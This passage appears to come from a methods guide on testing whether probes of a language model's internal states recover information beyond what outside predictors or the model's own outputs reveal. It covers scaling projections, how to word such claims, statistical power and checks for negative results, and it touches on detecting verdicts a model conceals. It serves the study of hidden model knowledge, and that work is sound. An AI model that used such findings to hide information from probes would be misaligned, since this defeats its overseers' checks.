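This is above the inside predictor's 78.0%, so the gap would eventually close. But projected accuracy is only 76.1% at 512 billion parameters, and passing 78.0% takes three more eightfold increases, to about 262 trillion. Even if the projection is right, the inside predictor keeps a lead at any size the evaluator could afford.

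The projection itself is weak evidence. The formula has three adjustable quantities (a starting accuracy, a first gain and a ratio), so it fits any three such points perfectly and leaves none to test it. It is also very sensitive to small errors:

| Accuracy of the 8-billion outsider | Ratio of gains | Projected limit |
|---|---|---|
| 71.5% | 0.857 | 92.5% |
| 72.0% | 0.625 | 78.7% |
| 72.5% | 0.444 | 76.1% |

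A half-point change in the outside predictor's score is ten questions out of 2,000, which is less than the score's standard error. Yet that change determines whether the outside predictor easily overtakes the inside predictor or never reaches it. The inside predictor's score is also uncertain, and a better probe might raise it.

A fourth outsider would test the formula, and it can be smaller than the other three. The formula implies a gain of 6.4 points between an outsider with 125 million parameters and the next size up, so the smaller one should score 61.6%. If it scores 66% instead, the gains do not shrink at a constant ratio, and there is little reason to trust the projected limit.

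Increasing size is also only one way to strengthen an outside predictor, and the curves in the previous section mostly come from varying the training data. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a reason to try generally more capable models. When models explained their own and each other's behaviour, success depended at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whether the behaviour was its own. A capable outsider can also predict models better than they predict themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed the targets' predictions about themselves, with a paired 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.19 for the difference in correlation.

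### Matching the wording to the evidence

The four wordings below make different claims, and the example supports only two of them.

| Wording | What the evaluator has to show | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| "Predictable from internal states" | The inside predictor beats the most common outcome on new cases | Supported |
| "Not predicted by the outsiders tried" | It beats the best of a stated list of outsiders, with equal labels and tuning | Supported for the 3.5-point gap |
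| "Beyond any outsider within this budget" | No method within the stated limits could match it | Not shown |
| "Known but not displayed" | The internal states add to what a trained predictor can get from the target's outputs | Not tested |

Showing that information can be predicted from a model's internal states does not establish that it is private to the model, since the same information may be in the question. A control with arbitrary labels can support the claim of predictability by ruling out memorisation.

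"Not predicted by the outsiders tried" should describe only the difference, because the largest outsider in the example predicts most of the outcomes correctly. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes identified the capability needed for 79% of deliberately misleading requests, while three text-based baselines did so for about 62%. The paper concludes that the probes capture information "beyond the surface cues exploited by the tested baselines", a careful wording that allows for the possibility that a better baseline might narrow the gap.

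The word "any" makes the third wording much harder to justify, because an experiment can test only some of the possible methods. The definition by Song and colleagues has the same problem. The evaluator can make the claim more plausible by including near-copies of the target and combinations of outsiders, and by inviting other people to beat the result within the same limits. Occasionally the experiment's design proves the claim. In Jack Lindsey's experiment, the prompt was the same whether or not he had altered the model's internal states, so an outsider who saw only the prompt could not detect the change, however much computing it had. The proof does not cover outsiders with access to other information.

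"Known but not displayed" compares the target's states with its own outputs, so it is not a stronger version of the other three. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers carry almost no information. If the output probabilities rank the cases well, the model's threshold for answering is wrong. If the probabilities do not rank them well but a probe does, the verdict is concealed, and only this situation clearly supports saying "known but not displayed." If neither ranks them well, linear probes have found nothing to recover.

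The output baseline also needs training. When the researchers told a four-billion-parameter model to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its output probabilities had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. A trained baseline would learn to reverse the scores and reach 0.97, whereas an untrained one would make the model appear to fail completely.

The evaluator also has to justify calling the information "known". Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic problems and found that a probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. On invalid conclusions that swapped the roles of the things in the sentence, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. This larger drop is much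 better evidence that the model had worked out what followed from the premises. Singh and colleagues argue that even information no outsider can get does not show that a model represents its own states as such.

### When no gap appears

Suppose instead that, in the example, only the inside predictor got 115 of the questions right and only the outsider got another 115 right. The gap would be zero, with an interval of −1.5 to +1.5 points, which is compatible with a real advantage of one point. The evaluator would need about 9,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage that small at the usual 5% significance level. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for such comparisons, notes that many standard language test sets are too small for the effects that researchers claim.

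The evaluator can still reach a useful negative conclusion by deciding beforehand how large a gap would matter. If that threshold is two points, an interval of −1.5 to +1.5 rules out a gap that matters between these two predictors on this kind of question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits, but also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Understated standard errors make the interval too narrow, which can make an inconclusive result look like a decisive negative one.

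Even a precisely estimated difference of zero applies only to the predictors compared. The probe may have used the wrong layer or token, had too few examples, or been too simple for how the states encode the information. The model may also hold a fact that it did not need to retrieve when the evaluator recorded its states. Two predictors can also score equally while using different information. In the modified example, the inside predictor is right on 115 questions that the outside predictor misses. The conditional method of Hewitt and colleagues can detect such a difference without the selection problem of disagreement subsets.

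Two checks on the procedure make a negative result more informative. First, the evaluator compares two training runs of the same outside predictor. Any consistent gap between them must come from a fault in the method. Second, the evaluator plants a random secret in a copy of the target, confirms that it affects the copy's behaviour, and tests whether the inside predictor finds it. If the inside predictor misses the planted secret, its failure on the original model is weak evidence about what that model knows.
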